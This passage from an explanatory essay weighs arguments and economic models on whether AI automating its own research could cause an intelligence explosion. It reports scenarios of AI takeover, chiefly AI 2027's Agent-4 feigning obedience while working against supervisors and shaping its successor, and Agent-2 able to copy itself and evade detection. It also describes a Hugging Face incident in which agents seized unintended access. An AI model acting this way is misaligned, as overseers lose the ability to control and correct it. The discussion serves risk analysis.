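| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 years | 25 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 years | 250 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
| Superintelligence | – | 2,000 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

The multiplier begins at only five because coding is one part of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that the superhuman coder speeds up coding about a hundredfold, but people must still decide what to try next and wait for experiments to run. A superhuman researcher would also decide what to try next. At 25 times human speed, the 19 years of work to the following milestone would take about nine months, and at 250 times it would take four weeks. The speed rises along the way, so the median is about four months. Each milestone would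 be harder for people to reach than the last, but in the forecast the multiplier rises faster than the difficulty, so the dates stay close together.

The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for how long human researchers alone would take to complete the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years. They say the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement because there is too little evidence to do otherwise. The forecast is therefore better evidence that an explosion is possible than that one will happen by a given date. *AI 2027* also allows that even a hundredfold speed-up might last only weeks or months before the easy improvements ran out, so how powerful AI became would depend on how much was left to find.

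The team thought events would probably move more slowly than in the story. 2027 was their single most likely year, but several of them had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and one co-author, in *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". They have since moved their dates both later and earlier.

The step from superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence is one of the most disputed parts of the argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that evidence of faster AI research has no bearing on this step. An AI might be an excellent AI researcher and still lack the data to learn medicine, management or law, which it could not get by running experiments on a computer. Patel accepts that today's models are worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem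 but can't edit his videos. Even so, GPT-6 does almost everything far better than GPT-3 did, and he expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between those two models. He also argues that new learning methods tend to be useful well beyond their first purpose. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, but it also works for writing and images. This example supports Patel's claim about methods but does not fully answer Tadepalli's point about data.

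### Where AI researchers disagree

Clark works for Anthropic, which sells AI and, as Fortune (2026) noted, was preparing to go public when it published its warning. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) gathered a wider range of views for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewing 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits.

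Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. These proportions can't be generalized to AI research as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", workshops on related subjects or recommendations. People who take the idea seriously were probably more likely to be invited and to accept.

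People can worry about automated research without expecting a runaway loop. In 16 of the interviews, people cited technical limits, most often a shortage of computing power, as reasons to doubt that growth would be explosive. The most common reasons for concern were that automated research would make other AI risks worse and that society would not adapt in time. Both could happen even if progress were fast but steady. The interviewers also mixed two kinds of growth in their definition of an intelligence explosion. They described each round of improvement as faster than the last, but the result as only "exponential growth", so people who accepted the idea may have had different speeds in mind.

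The clearest split was between companies and universities. Most interviewees at leading AI companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. Believers may also be more likely to join such companies. These explanations could all be partly true, and 25 interviews cannot show which matters most.

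Both groups distinguished in much the same way between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two people said the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. A PhD student said it would be a milestone if an AI proposed a new way to refine trained models and showed that it worked on a model with about 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The interviews took place before most of the 2026 results in mathematics, and some of the sceptics may since have changed their minds.

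### From an intelligence explosion to a loss of control

People link the loop to a loss of control because AI would be building its successors while people found the work harder to follow, and small errors could build up. Clark gives the example of a method for making AI behave as intended that is 99.9% accurate. If errors accumulate with each generation of AI and nobody ever corrects them, accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and just over 60% after 500. Favaro and Clark also consider the opposite possibility, that better AI would find better ways to keep its successors safe, and say that this is one of the things they are least certain about.

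Outsiders might not see the problem developing. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear view on this, half expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves, and only four expected companies to release them. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), OpenAI has also warned that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers do not share what they know about it.

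An intelligence explosion would not by itself mean that AI took over. An AI would also need goals that conflicted with what people wanted, and enough access to computers, money or weapons to act on them. People would also have to fail to notice in time to stop it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 could probably break into other companies' servers, copy itself there and avoid detection, but the tests do not show whether it would want to.

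Agent-4 has goals of its own, according to a summary of *AI 2027*. It appears to obey while working against its supervisors, and it prepares to shape its successor, Agent-5, to suit itself. OpenBrain has already handed it most of the research, so it can do this without breaking in anywhere. This is the strongest link between the loop and a takeover, because a company that automates its research gives AI much of the access it would need. Whether the AI would have hostile goals is a separate question. In the Hugging Face incident, agents obtained access that nobody had meant them to have and adopted goals from one another, but they were trying to pass a test.

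Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes several dates, including when AI takes over AI research, when people can no longer change the outcome, and when AI is visibly in charge. Forecasts of one of these events are easy to mistake for forecasts of another. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who expects a smooth takeoff, now sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist within a year. This figure comes from Patel's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. It refers to what AI will be able to do, and the chance that AI would actually overthrow a government must be lower.

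In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, while the researcher Ege Erdil put it at around 20%. Both thought even 20% was high enough to require a serious plan. They also disagreed about how well AIs would treat people if the AIs far outnumbered and outthought them, and about how reassuring it is that today's AIs mostly seem nice.

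## The case that AI will keep improving without a runaway

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, considers an intelligence explosion before 2029 unlikely, but he expects AI to keep improving. He predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots to fold laundry about as fast as a person does. His median date for full automation is 2040, meaning he considers it about as likely to come before then as after.

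Erdil's main disagreement with Kokotajlo is about whether better software alone could cause an explosion. AI would have to keep finding more productive ways to use the same chips and roughly the same data, and the feedback would have to last through many tenfold improvements. Ten years of progress might then happen in six months. Erdil told Patel that there was not enough evidence to be confident of this, and put the chance at 10% to 20% over the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate after that, and weaknesses such as AI's inefficient use of data to disappear fairly quickly.

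Erdil's estimate allows for an explosion in the 2030s, and he is less sceptical than he used to be. In April 2025 he and Tamay Besiroglu, who had both worked at Epoch AI, told Patel that AGI was about three decades away. According to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), they expected it in 2045 or later and did not find an intelligence explosion plausible. AGI and full automation may differ slightly, so the dates are only roughly comparable, but Erdil's estimates of both the timing and the likelihood of an explosion have moved towards Kokotajlo's.

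### Doubts about the explosion and doubts about AI

Some sceptics doubt AI's abilities, like the Sydney academics who said it cannot learn as it goes along. Others accept that AI will become very capable, but doubt that it will speed up its own development more and more. New results in mathematics are a much bigger problem for the first group than for the second.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, probably the best-known sceptics of a runaway, are in the second group. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the title is less dismissive than it sounds. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025)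 warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers who had come round to the thesis because of that disappointment might not have understood it.

Erdil and Kokotajlo both expect AI to reach full automation, but they disagree about whether it will get there in a sudden rush. So at least two basic disagreements remain, although the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the only one left is whether AI will come to do everything people can do, but better.

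### Losses in every round

In *Lossy self-improvement*, written for Interconnects early in 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI has begun to improve itself but explains why this might not lead to a runaway. He says a runaway would require AI to keep producing better AI, each model to bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the process to lose no efficiency as it continues. Lambert expects friction to prevent all three. He thinks progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight, though he also expects destabilising changes within a few years and thinks AI might soon meet the everyday definition of AGI.

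Some of the loss arises because AI agents are good at improving a single measure, such as a model's error when it predicts unseen text, but a lower error does not always make a model more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together instead of improving one measure. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other things. If so, the agents that reached about half of the human experts' score on PostTrainBench were much less than halfway to replacing those experts.

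Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher who used to write code by hand gains a great deal from running three or four agents. Some people can get more value from 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same trouble before long. Copies of one model also tend to come up with the same ideas, so the ten-thousandth copy adds very little. Finally, company leaders argue over who gets the chips. Lambert thinks this slows progress only slightly, but he doubts that anyone will give AI billions of dollars of computing power to use entirely on its own.

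Patel points out that new learning methods tend to be useful well beyond their first purpose. This partly answers the worry about single numbers, because such advances show up on many measures at once, so agents are less likely to spend years improving a number that turns out not to matter. It does not help much with the last 1% to 3%, where one improvement spoils another.

Lambert's argument also has a gap, because a loop can lose much of its gain to friction in every round and still run away. Suppose the first round of improvement takes twelve months and each new model would, without friction, make the next round go 30% faster. The rounds would keep getting shorter, and on paper infinitely many of them would fit into 52 months. If friction removed half of the gain, so that each round went only 15% faster than the last, they would fit into 92 months, so friction would only delay the explosion.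 To stop the acceleration, friction has to either remove the whole gain or grow from round to round.

Lambert does think that it grows. He writes that the more computing power and agents a company uses on a problem, "the more loss and repetition shows up". He also cites the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. The evidence he quotes is that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak support, because patents vary enormously in importance and AI companies have made great progress without understanding intelligence very well. Patel notes that fifteen years of progress in deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, took little new theory.

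Lambert's better evidence is the recent history of language models, which he sees as a series of S-shaped curves. Each one starts slowly, rises steeply and then levels off. Companies made models much bigger, which led to GPT-4 in 2023, and by 2025 they had taught models to reason at length before answering. In 2026 they were using AI to improve the whole process of building AI. The beginning of such a curve looks exponential, so Lambert would also expect a year of very fast progress. The curves can still add up to steady exponential growth if a new one keeps starting in time. Lambert doubts that AI will find the next one, since he thinks it is much better at refining an approach than at replacing it. Clark replies that most progress between breakthroughs is routine engineering. That is a reason to expect growth to continue for a while, but not to expect it to keep getting faster.

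### Slow adoption and real-world testing

Narayanan and Kapoor's original argument is mostly about what happens outside AI companies. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, such as the language model, from the products people build with it, such as an AI code editor. People then have to try the products and adapt to them. Testing a model shows little about whether the products are useful. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes the pair's conclusion that the large effects on the economy and society will be slow, "on the timescale of decades".

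Testing in the real world is one reason for the delay. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss self-driving cars and agents that book travel, which have to fail in real conditions before they can learn from those failures. Developers must wait for the data, and people may not want to be test subjects.

This is a good reason to expect daily life to change more slowly than AI does. It is a much weaker reason to expect slow AI research, because AI companies use their own AI and run most of their experiments on computers. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), the researcher Tom Davidson writes that he thinks neither a shortage of data nor AI that excels in the lab but not outside it would stop a software-driven intelligence explosion. Slow adoption also gives little protection against accidents, since the agents that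 attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal test.

In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a July talk, Narayanan says that the framework is correct unless and until something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He therefore needs a separate argument that this won't happen, and he gave one in September, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research AI was doing.

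People were reading the chart as a sign of an approaching explosion. Narayanan replied that several steps separate the chart from an explosion, and that each might fail. Giving AI a task is different from having it finish the task unaided. Automating every task would still not automate the whole process, and an automated process might not produce faster progress. If progress did speed up, AI would not necessarily be improving itself, or improving explosively.

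His main evidence is what happened to programming. In 2025 many people expected the output of software companies to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, but according to Narayanan they release software only moderately faster, still need people, and have yet to show clear benefits for users. He expects AI research to go the same way. The comparison is useful because it draws on what happened after the milestone, which most forecasters have to guess. But AI companies may gain more from automation than ordinary software companies do. Patel cites METR's finding in November that Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. That is a bigger gain than Narayanan's comparison would suggest, but much smaller than an explosion.

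He also worries that AI could make researchers busier without speeding up science. By most measures, he says, scientific progress has slowed even as individual scientists have become more productive. Papers and experiments are easy to count, but real progress often becomes clear only years later, so people may pursue output instead. AI could make this worse if everyone used similar models and had similar ideas. AI research is less exposed to the problem than most sciences because a company can test a new model as soon as it finishes training, although, as Lambert points out, tests measure usefulness only indirectly.

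Lastly, Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck even if AI does every task that anyone can write down. Once people understand a job well enough to specify it, they can hand it to AI, which leaves them with the parts that are hard to define, such as deciding what the task should be or noticing that two results don't fit together. theahura sees no reason why AI could not do this too, including managing other AIs, and suggests paying people to record themselves at the work and training AI on the recordings. That might be slow for judgements whose quality only becomes clear months later. But it is hard to name a part of the job that AI could never learn, and AI's current limits have been a poor guide to what it can do a year later.

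Narayanan may not need such a part, because he thinks that people *should* stay in the process. He calls the human bottleneck essential for control and suggests that governments regulate fully closed loops instead of limiting computing power. He quotes OpenAI's statement that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening and that companies should not pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely". His forecast is therefore partly about what companies and governments will choose. Even if he is right about everything else, it could fail if a company in a race took its people out of the loop.

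### Intelligence that depends on its surroundings

An older objection is that a mind cannot become much more powerful on its own. Chollet, an AI researcher, made it in a November 2017 essay, "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion", where he attributes the idea of an intelligence explosion to a profound misunderstanding of intelligence. In his summary, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, a brain is one part of a larger system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Most human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in civilisation, and people are now limited by their environment rather than their brains. If that is right, a better brain in the same surroundings would not achieve much more.

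Chollet had mocked believers in an intelligence explosion for treating intelligence as a superpower that lets its owners reshape their environment. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky said that this was a good description of how a chimpanzee would see a human, and that the civilisation of 2017 might look magical to people in 1517.

The second comparison supports Chollet more than Yudkowsky. People in 1517 had much the same brains as people in 2017, so the difference between them came from five centuries of accumulated knowledge and tools. The chimpanzee comparison is harder for Chollet to answer. Chimpanzees have had the same planet and as much time, but have not built a civilisation, and part of the reason must be their brains. Together, the comparisons suggest that a mind needs both ability and surroundings, and that a big enough difference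 in ability can change which surroundings a mind can build.

AI has also changed since 2017 in a way that weakens Chollet's objection. Language models learn from a large part of what people have written, so they start with much of the knowledge that Chollet says is stored in civilisation. They can also search the web, run programs and leave notes for one another. His argument still applies to what AI cannot get by reading. An AI doing research would have to wait for chips and experiments even if its ideas were excellent, and those are also part of its environment.

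Yudkowsky also argued that AI can make sudden gains without a runaway loop, a point both sides can accept. Programs that play the board game Go had just improved very quickly without redesigning themselves. Someone who rejects the loop should therefore still be prepared for surprises.

### What the "self" in self-improvement includes

Salvaggio's question about what counts as the "self" in self-improvement leads to a similar conclusion. If the self is only the model, it depends on outsiders for its data, chips and goals. If it is the whole company, self-improvement is real but not new, because companies of people and computers have been building better AI for years without an intelligence explosion.

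If AI took over more and more of the company's work, progress might speed up whatever people decided to call the "self". But asking what counts as the "self" draws attention to the parts of the loop that still come from outside, and Salvaggio thinks judgement is the most important of these. According to a technical paper that Salvaggio quotes, every improvement loop relies on the assumption that "some signal can substitute for human judgment".

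Mathematics and coding often provide a good signal because a computer can check the answers. Developers give a model problems of this kind, and training strengthens the patterns of text that led to correct answers. Salvaggio credits this method with much of the recent progress in both fields, but argues that this progress doesn't mean models are also getting better at work without such a signal. In a test in the summer of 2026, for example, agents kept going with research approaches that had clearly failed.

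Patel replies that AI can supply more of the missing parts than sceptics suppose, including the data. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared the datasets and model designs used for the first stage of training between 2019 and 2026. Patel says better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and from generating artificial data, and AI researchers can do both without being experts in medicine or law. An AI as good as those researchers could presumably do this work too. However, the study used public datasets and covered only the first stage of training, while Lambert's and Salvaggio's doubts are mostly about what comes later.

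Salvaggio also worries that a closed loop would run out of variety. Agents that are copies of one model tend to choose the same things, and Salvaggio compares the result to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until only noise is left. The Hugging Face incident partly supports this, since hundreds of agents joined the same misguided plan. But they also built on one another's discoveries, so copies of one model can evidently make progress together, at least when they have a definite target.

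### Which objections newer models have weakened

Several well-known doubts about AI have held up poorly. Two years ago Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why language models knew so much about so many fields but never connected ideas to make a discovery. By the autumn of 2026, AI was making such discoveries in mathematics and had produced hundreds of important results. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil used to argue that acting independently might be much harder for AI than specialised skill. Agents can now work alone for hours, which weakens that argument but doesn't refute it for work that takes months.

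Parts of Lambert's essay are also outdated. He wrote that it was unclear what language models would master in 2026 apart from coding and operating a computer through typed commands, but they have since mastered a good deal of research mathematics. He also compared today's agents to AutoML, a set of methods for finding model designs and settings automatically. AutoML attracted great excitement while he was a doctoral student but never changed his work. Agents that design and run whole experiments are much more capable than AutoML. Salvaggio's argument rests partly on the agents that failed to abandon bad approaches, and that part could be out of date within a year.

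Other objections would hold even if AI were much better than it is. Narayanan sets aside his own group's finding that agents lack creativity and judgement, because he thinks newer models might soon overcome this. A brilliant AI would still have to wait for data about the real world, and companies could still require people to approve its plans. Chollet's point about surroundings applies to any mind, however clever. Better models could make these objections matter less, for instance if AI learns to get more from each experiment.

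Measurements of AI research could settle Lambert's argument about growing losses and Erdil's about the lack of evidence, unlike the other arguments. The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the measurements already point against an intelligence explosion. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), he argues that each gain in AI's ability should speed up research by less than the one before.

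## Would the self-improvement loop speed up or fade? The mathematics and the data

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone accelerate. Its strength depends on two opposing effects. Better AI can do more research, which speeds up progress, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. Economists have a simple model that compares these effects and gives a clear threshold above which the loop accelerates and below which it fades, but there is too little data to show which side of it AI will be on.

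### A simple model of the loop

The economist Charles Jones introduced the model in 1995 to describe progress by human researchers. To apply it to AI, suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and AI does all its research. Software efficiency is the useful work the company gets from each chip. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the company does twice as much research each month.

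The next doubling also takes more research than the last. How much more depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For example, if doubling the effort makes software four times as efficient, *r* is 2.

If *r* is 1, cumulative effort has to double every time efficiency does, so each doubling takes twice as much new research as the one before. Twice as many AI researchers finish it in the same time, and the pace never changes. For any other value, the amount of new research grows by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) with each doubling, while the workforce still grows by a factor of two. This gives a rule:

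time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

When *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the last, so a workforce twice the size finishes it in 0.89 times as long. When *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much research, so even with twice the workforce it takes 1.19 times as long as the last. Every case in the table starts with a doubling that takes 12 months.

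| | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd doubling | 10.7 months | 12 months | 14.3 months |
| 3rd doubling | 9.5 months | 12 months | 17.0 months |
| 5th doubling | 7.6 months | 12 months | 24.0 months |
| 10th doubling | 4.2 months | 12 months | 57.1 months |
| All ten | 6.3 years | 10 years | 24.6 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. If *r* stayed at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 110 months, so on paper efficiency would become infinite in just over nine years. If *r* stayed at 0.8, efficiency would keep rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. The two cases are hard to tell apart early on because the second doubling would take 10.7 months in the first case and 14.3 in the second, and nobody can measure software efficiency that precisely.

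A loop that fades can still achieve a lot first, because replacing people with AI would cause a jump in research effort whatever the value of *r*. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), a review of the evidence, estimates how big that jump might be. OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. If expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models, the company could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. The true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower, but leading companies now employ only thousands of researchers.

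Suppose that this workforce cut the doubling time to one month and that *r* was 0.8. Each doubling would take longer than the last, and after four and a half years a doubling would take nearly a year. By then, software efficiency would have doubled 14 times, a 16,000-fold increase. So an *r* below 1 rules out a runaway but still allows several years of very fast progress.

Economists usually write the model as an equation:

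d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *E*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

*A* is software efficiency, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it improves, *E* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β is above zero if improvements get harder to find. When AI does all the research, *E* is proportional to *A*, so d*A*/d*t* is proportional to *A*^(1 + λ − β). Growth is exponential if this power is 1 and faster than exponential if it is higher, which happens when *r*, the ratio λ/β, is above 1. The table takes λ to be 1. With a smaller λ and the same *r*, the doublings would change in length more gradually.

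### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* from past progress in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above 1, which implies a loop that speeds up. But the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third excludes a loop that fades.

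Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes each doubling take 76% as long as the last. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every four and a half months. Starting from that rate, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times faster than today after about a year and a half. The same formula reaches infinity less than two months later, so it must stop being accurate at some point. They expect *r* to fall below 1 eventually, because computing has physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

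The average λ of 1.40 is a reason for caution. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery, whereas in the standard model extra researchers get in each other's way. An estimate that conflicts with this usual assumption suggests a problem with either the data or the model. The effect on timing is small, however. If λ is really 1 and *r* is unchanged, the tenfold speed-up takes nearly two years instead of a year and a half.

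The data are crude. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area. This count leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped, but a broader count would include people who contributed nothing. Either error distorts *r* if the number of people counted grew at a different rate from the number who contributed.

A bigger problem is that companies bought far more computing power during the same years. Some of the progress credited to better software may have depended on the extra chips. The transformer, for example, brings large gains in training runs that use a lot of computing power but fairly small gains in smaller runs. If a company's supply of chips stopped growing, the company would find fewer such improvements, and *r* would be lower than the historical figures suggest.

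Other errors may work in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements after the first stage of training, such as better ways for a model to use tools. They also treat better AI as equivalent to more AI, although even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one brilliant one. And economists have tested this model on industries whose productivity grows by a few percent a year, so it might not work at all for a research workforce that doubles every few months.

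Because the estimates could be wrong in so many ways, they make acceleration plausible but don't show that it is likely. They do support the weaker conclusion that software progress would not keep accelerating without AI's help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2025 Forethought study by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson among the studies that found that better software alone does not speed up further improvements enough for growth to accelerate. The same is true of industries from farming to computer chips, which have needed more and more researchers to keep improving at a steady pace. AI would be different because its progress could supply the researchers. The number of researchers in the United States took about seventy years to grow a hundredfold, and Chan and colleagues think an AI workforce could grow that much in months or years.

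### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

The model reaches infinity because it treats the loop as continuous, as if each improvement immediately helped to find the next. In reality, AI researchers have to find an improvement and the company has to build it into a new model before that model can start work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the *generation time*.

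If every trip takes at least a month, a company can make no more than twelve trips in a year. Each trip improves the AI by a finite amount, so its ability is still finite at the end of the year, however large the gains were. Ability can head towards infinity at a fixed date (a vertical asymptote on a graph) only if infinitely many trips fit into a finite time. The generation time must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total time finite. Trips of one month, half a month, a quarter of a month and so on all fit into two months, but trips of one month, half a month, a third, a quarter and so on add up to a total that grows without limit.

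The size of each gain matters much less than how fast the generation time shrinks. Growth reaches an asymptote only if the generation time shrinks fast enough, however large the gains are. When it does, even small and diminishing gains are enough, provided that they add up without limit.

But growth can be faster than exponential without an asymptote. Ord gives the example of an AI whose ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the percentage keeps rising this way, ability eventually overtakes every exponential curve but is still finite in every month. The usual equation excludes this possibility because it makes the speed of progress proportional to a power of ability, and any power above 1 leads to an asymptote. If the speed is instead proportional to ability multiplied by its logarithm, growth is faster than exponential and never reaches infinity. Such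 growth is a rare special case in a continuous model, but it becomes the normal result of an accelerating loop once Ord allows for generation times.

Ord doubts that generation times can get close to zero. An AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but training a better model from scratch takes months, and replacing the most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The quick loops improve only a small part of the system, so they soon run out of things to improve. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can last three months or more, though companies might avoid this delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained.

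A minimum generation time would change the example in which *r* is 1.2. Suppose that each trip round the loop doubles efficiency and takes at least three months. The doublings get shorter for about seven years, until they reach that minimum. From then on, software efficiency doubles every three months, which is exponential growth at four times the original speed. Ord considers a path like this plausible, in which growth is exponential at human speed, accelerates, becomes exponential again at machine speed, and finally levels off as the improvements run out.

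This makes a singularity in the mathematical sense much less likely, though few people working on these models expected one. It is not very reassuring about safety because, as Ord points out, AI that simply made research ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into each year, with most of the same dangers, without changing the shape of the curve.

Ord's result also means that measurements over a few years can't prove or rule out an asymptote, because whether a curve has one depends on its whole future. The choice of measure matters too. A model that could do every kind of task in the test with perfect reliability would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still be less creative than a person or learn more slowly.

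### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

A fixed supply of chips limits both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments they can run. Twenty million researchers might have plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them.

How serious this is depends on whether thinking and computing power are *substitutes* or *complements*. They are substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, for example if researchers can use less computing power by choosing their experiments better or learning more from small ones. They are complements if each is of little use without more of the other, as would be the case if every good idea still needed a large and expensive test.

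Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is how much the mix of two inputs changes when their relative price does. The inputs are substitutes if the value is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At zero, companies have to use them in fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude that if thinking and computing power are substitutes, a software explosion is possible and depends on whether *r* is above 1. If they are complements, the fixed number of chips caps research effort. An explosion could then happen only if each improvement made the next so much easier that human researchers could have set one off without AI's help. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible.

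To find out which case applies, they collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 company-years in all. They compared researchers' pay and the price of computing power with how many researchers the companies employed and how much computing power they used. They analysed the figures in two ways and got opposite answers.

The first analysis measures computing power in the usual way, as a number of calculations. Calculations became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies shifted their spending towards them, as buyers do when one input can substitute for another. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58.

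The other analysis counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. Yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. If they could have replaced large experiments with more thinking by researchers, they should have moved away from experiments as the price rose. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which indicates that researchers and large experiments are very strong complements.

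The disagreement is therefore about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know, and their data could not settle it. They had no figures for most companies' research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues quote a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Getting the ratio wrong would not matter if the true ratio had stayed the same for ten years, but if it changed a lot, both results could be wrong, and the one about large experiments could be badly wrong.

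There is some evidence that small experiments can be enough. Researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and Chan and colleagues think more research could improve these predictions. But to remove the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, because the largest models would keep growing. More efficient software would not solve the problem, since it makes experiments and full-sized training runs cheaper by the same proportion, and companies would probably use the savings to train still larger models.

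### How strong the loop is today

The simple model assumes that doubling efficiency doubles research effort. In a paper first published in July 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop as it is now, while people still do much of the work, by calculating how much research effort actually rises when AI gets better.

Software efficiency has been roughly tripling each year, and so have the researchers and chips that companies use to improve it, which gives an *r* of about 1. At that value, progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of efficiency more than doubles research effort. From past models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For progress to keep accelerating, each ECI point must therefore raise research effort by more than about 15%.

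They compare this with a rough estimate of what AI has achieved so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by just under half, so the loop helps but would fade if companies stopped adding people and chips.

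The comparison probably makes AI look more helpful than it is. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and making an engineer faster does not speed up a whole research project by the same amount. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa uses the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce to argue that coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. A twofold gain would be only 4% per point.

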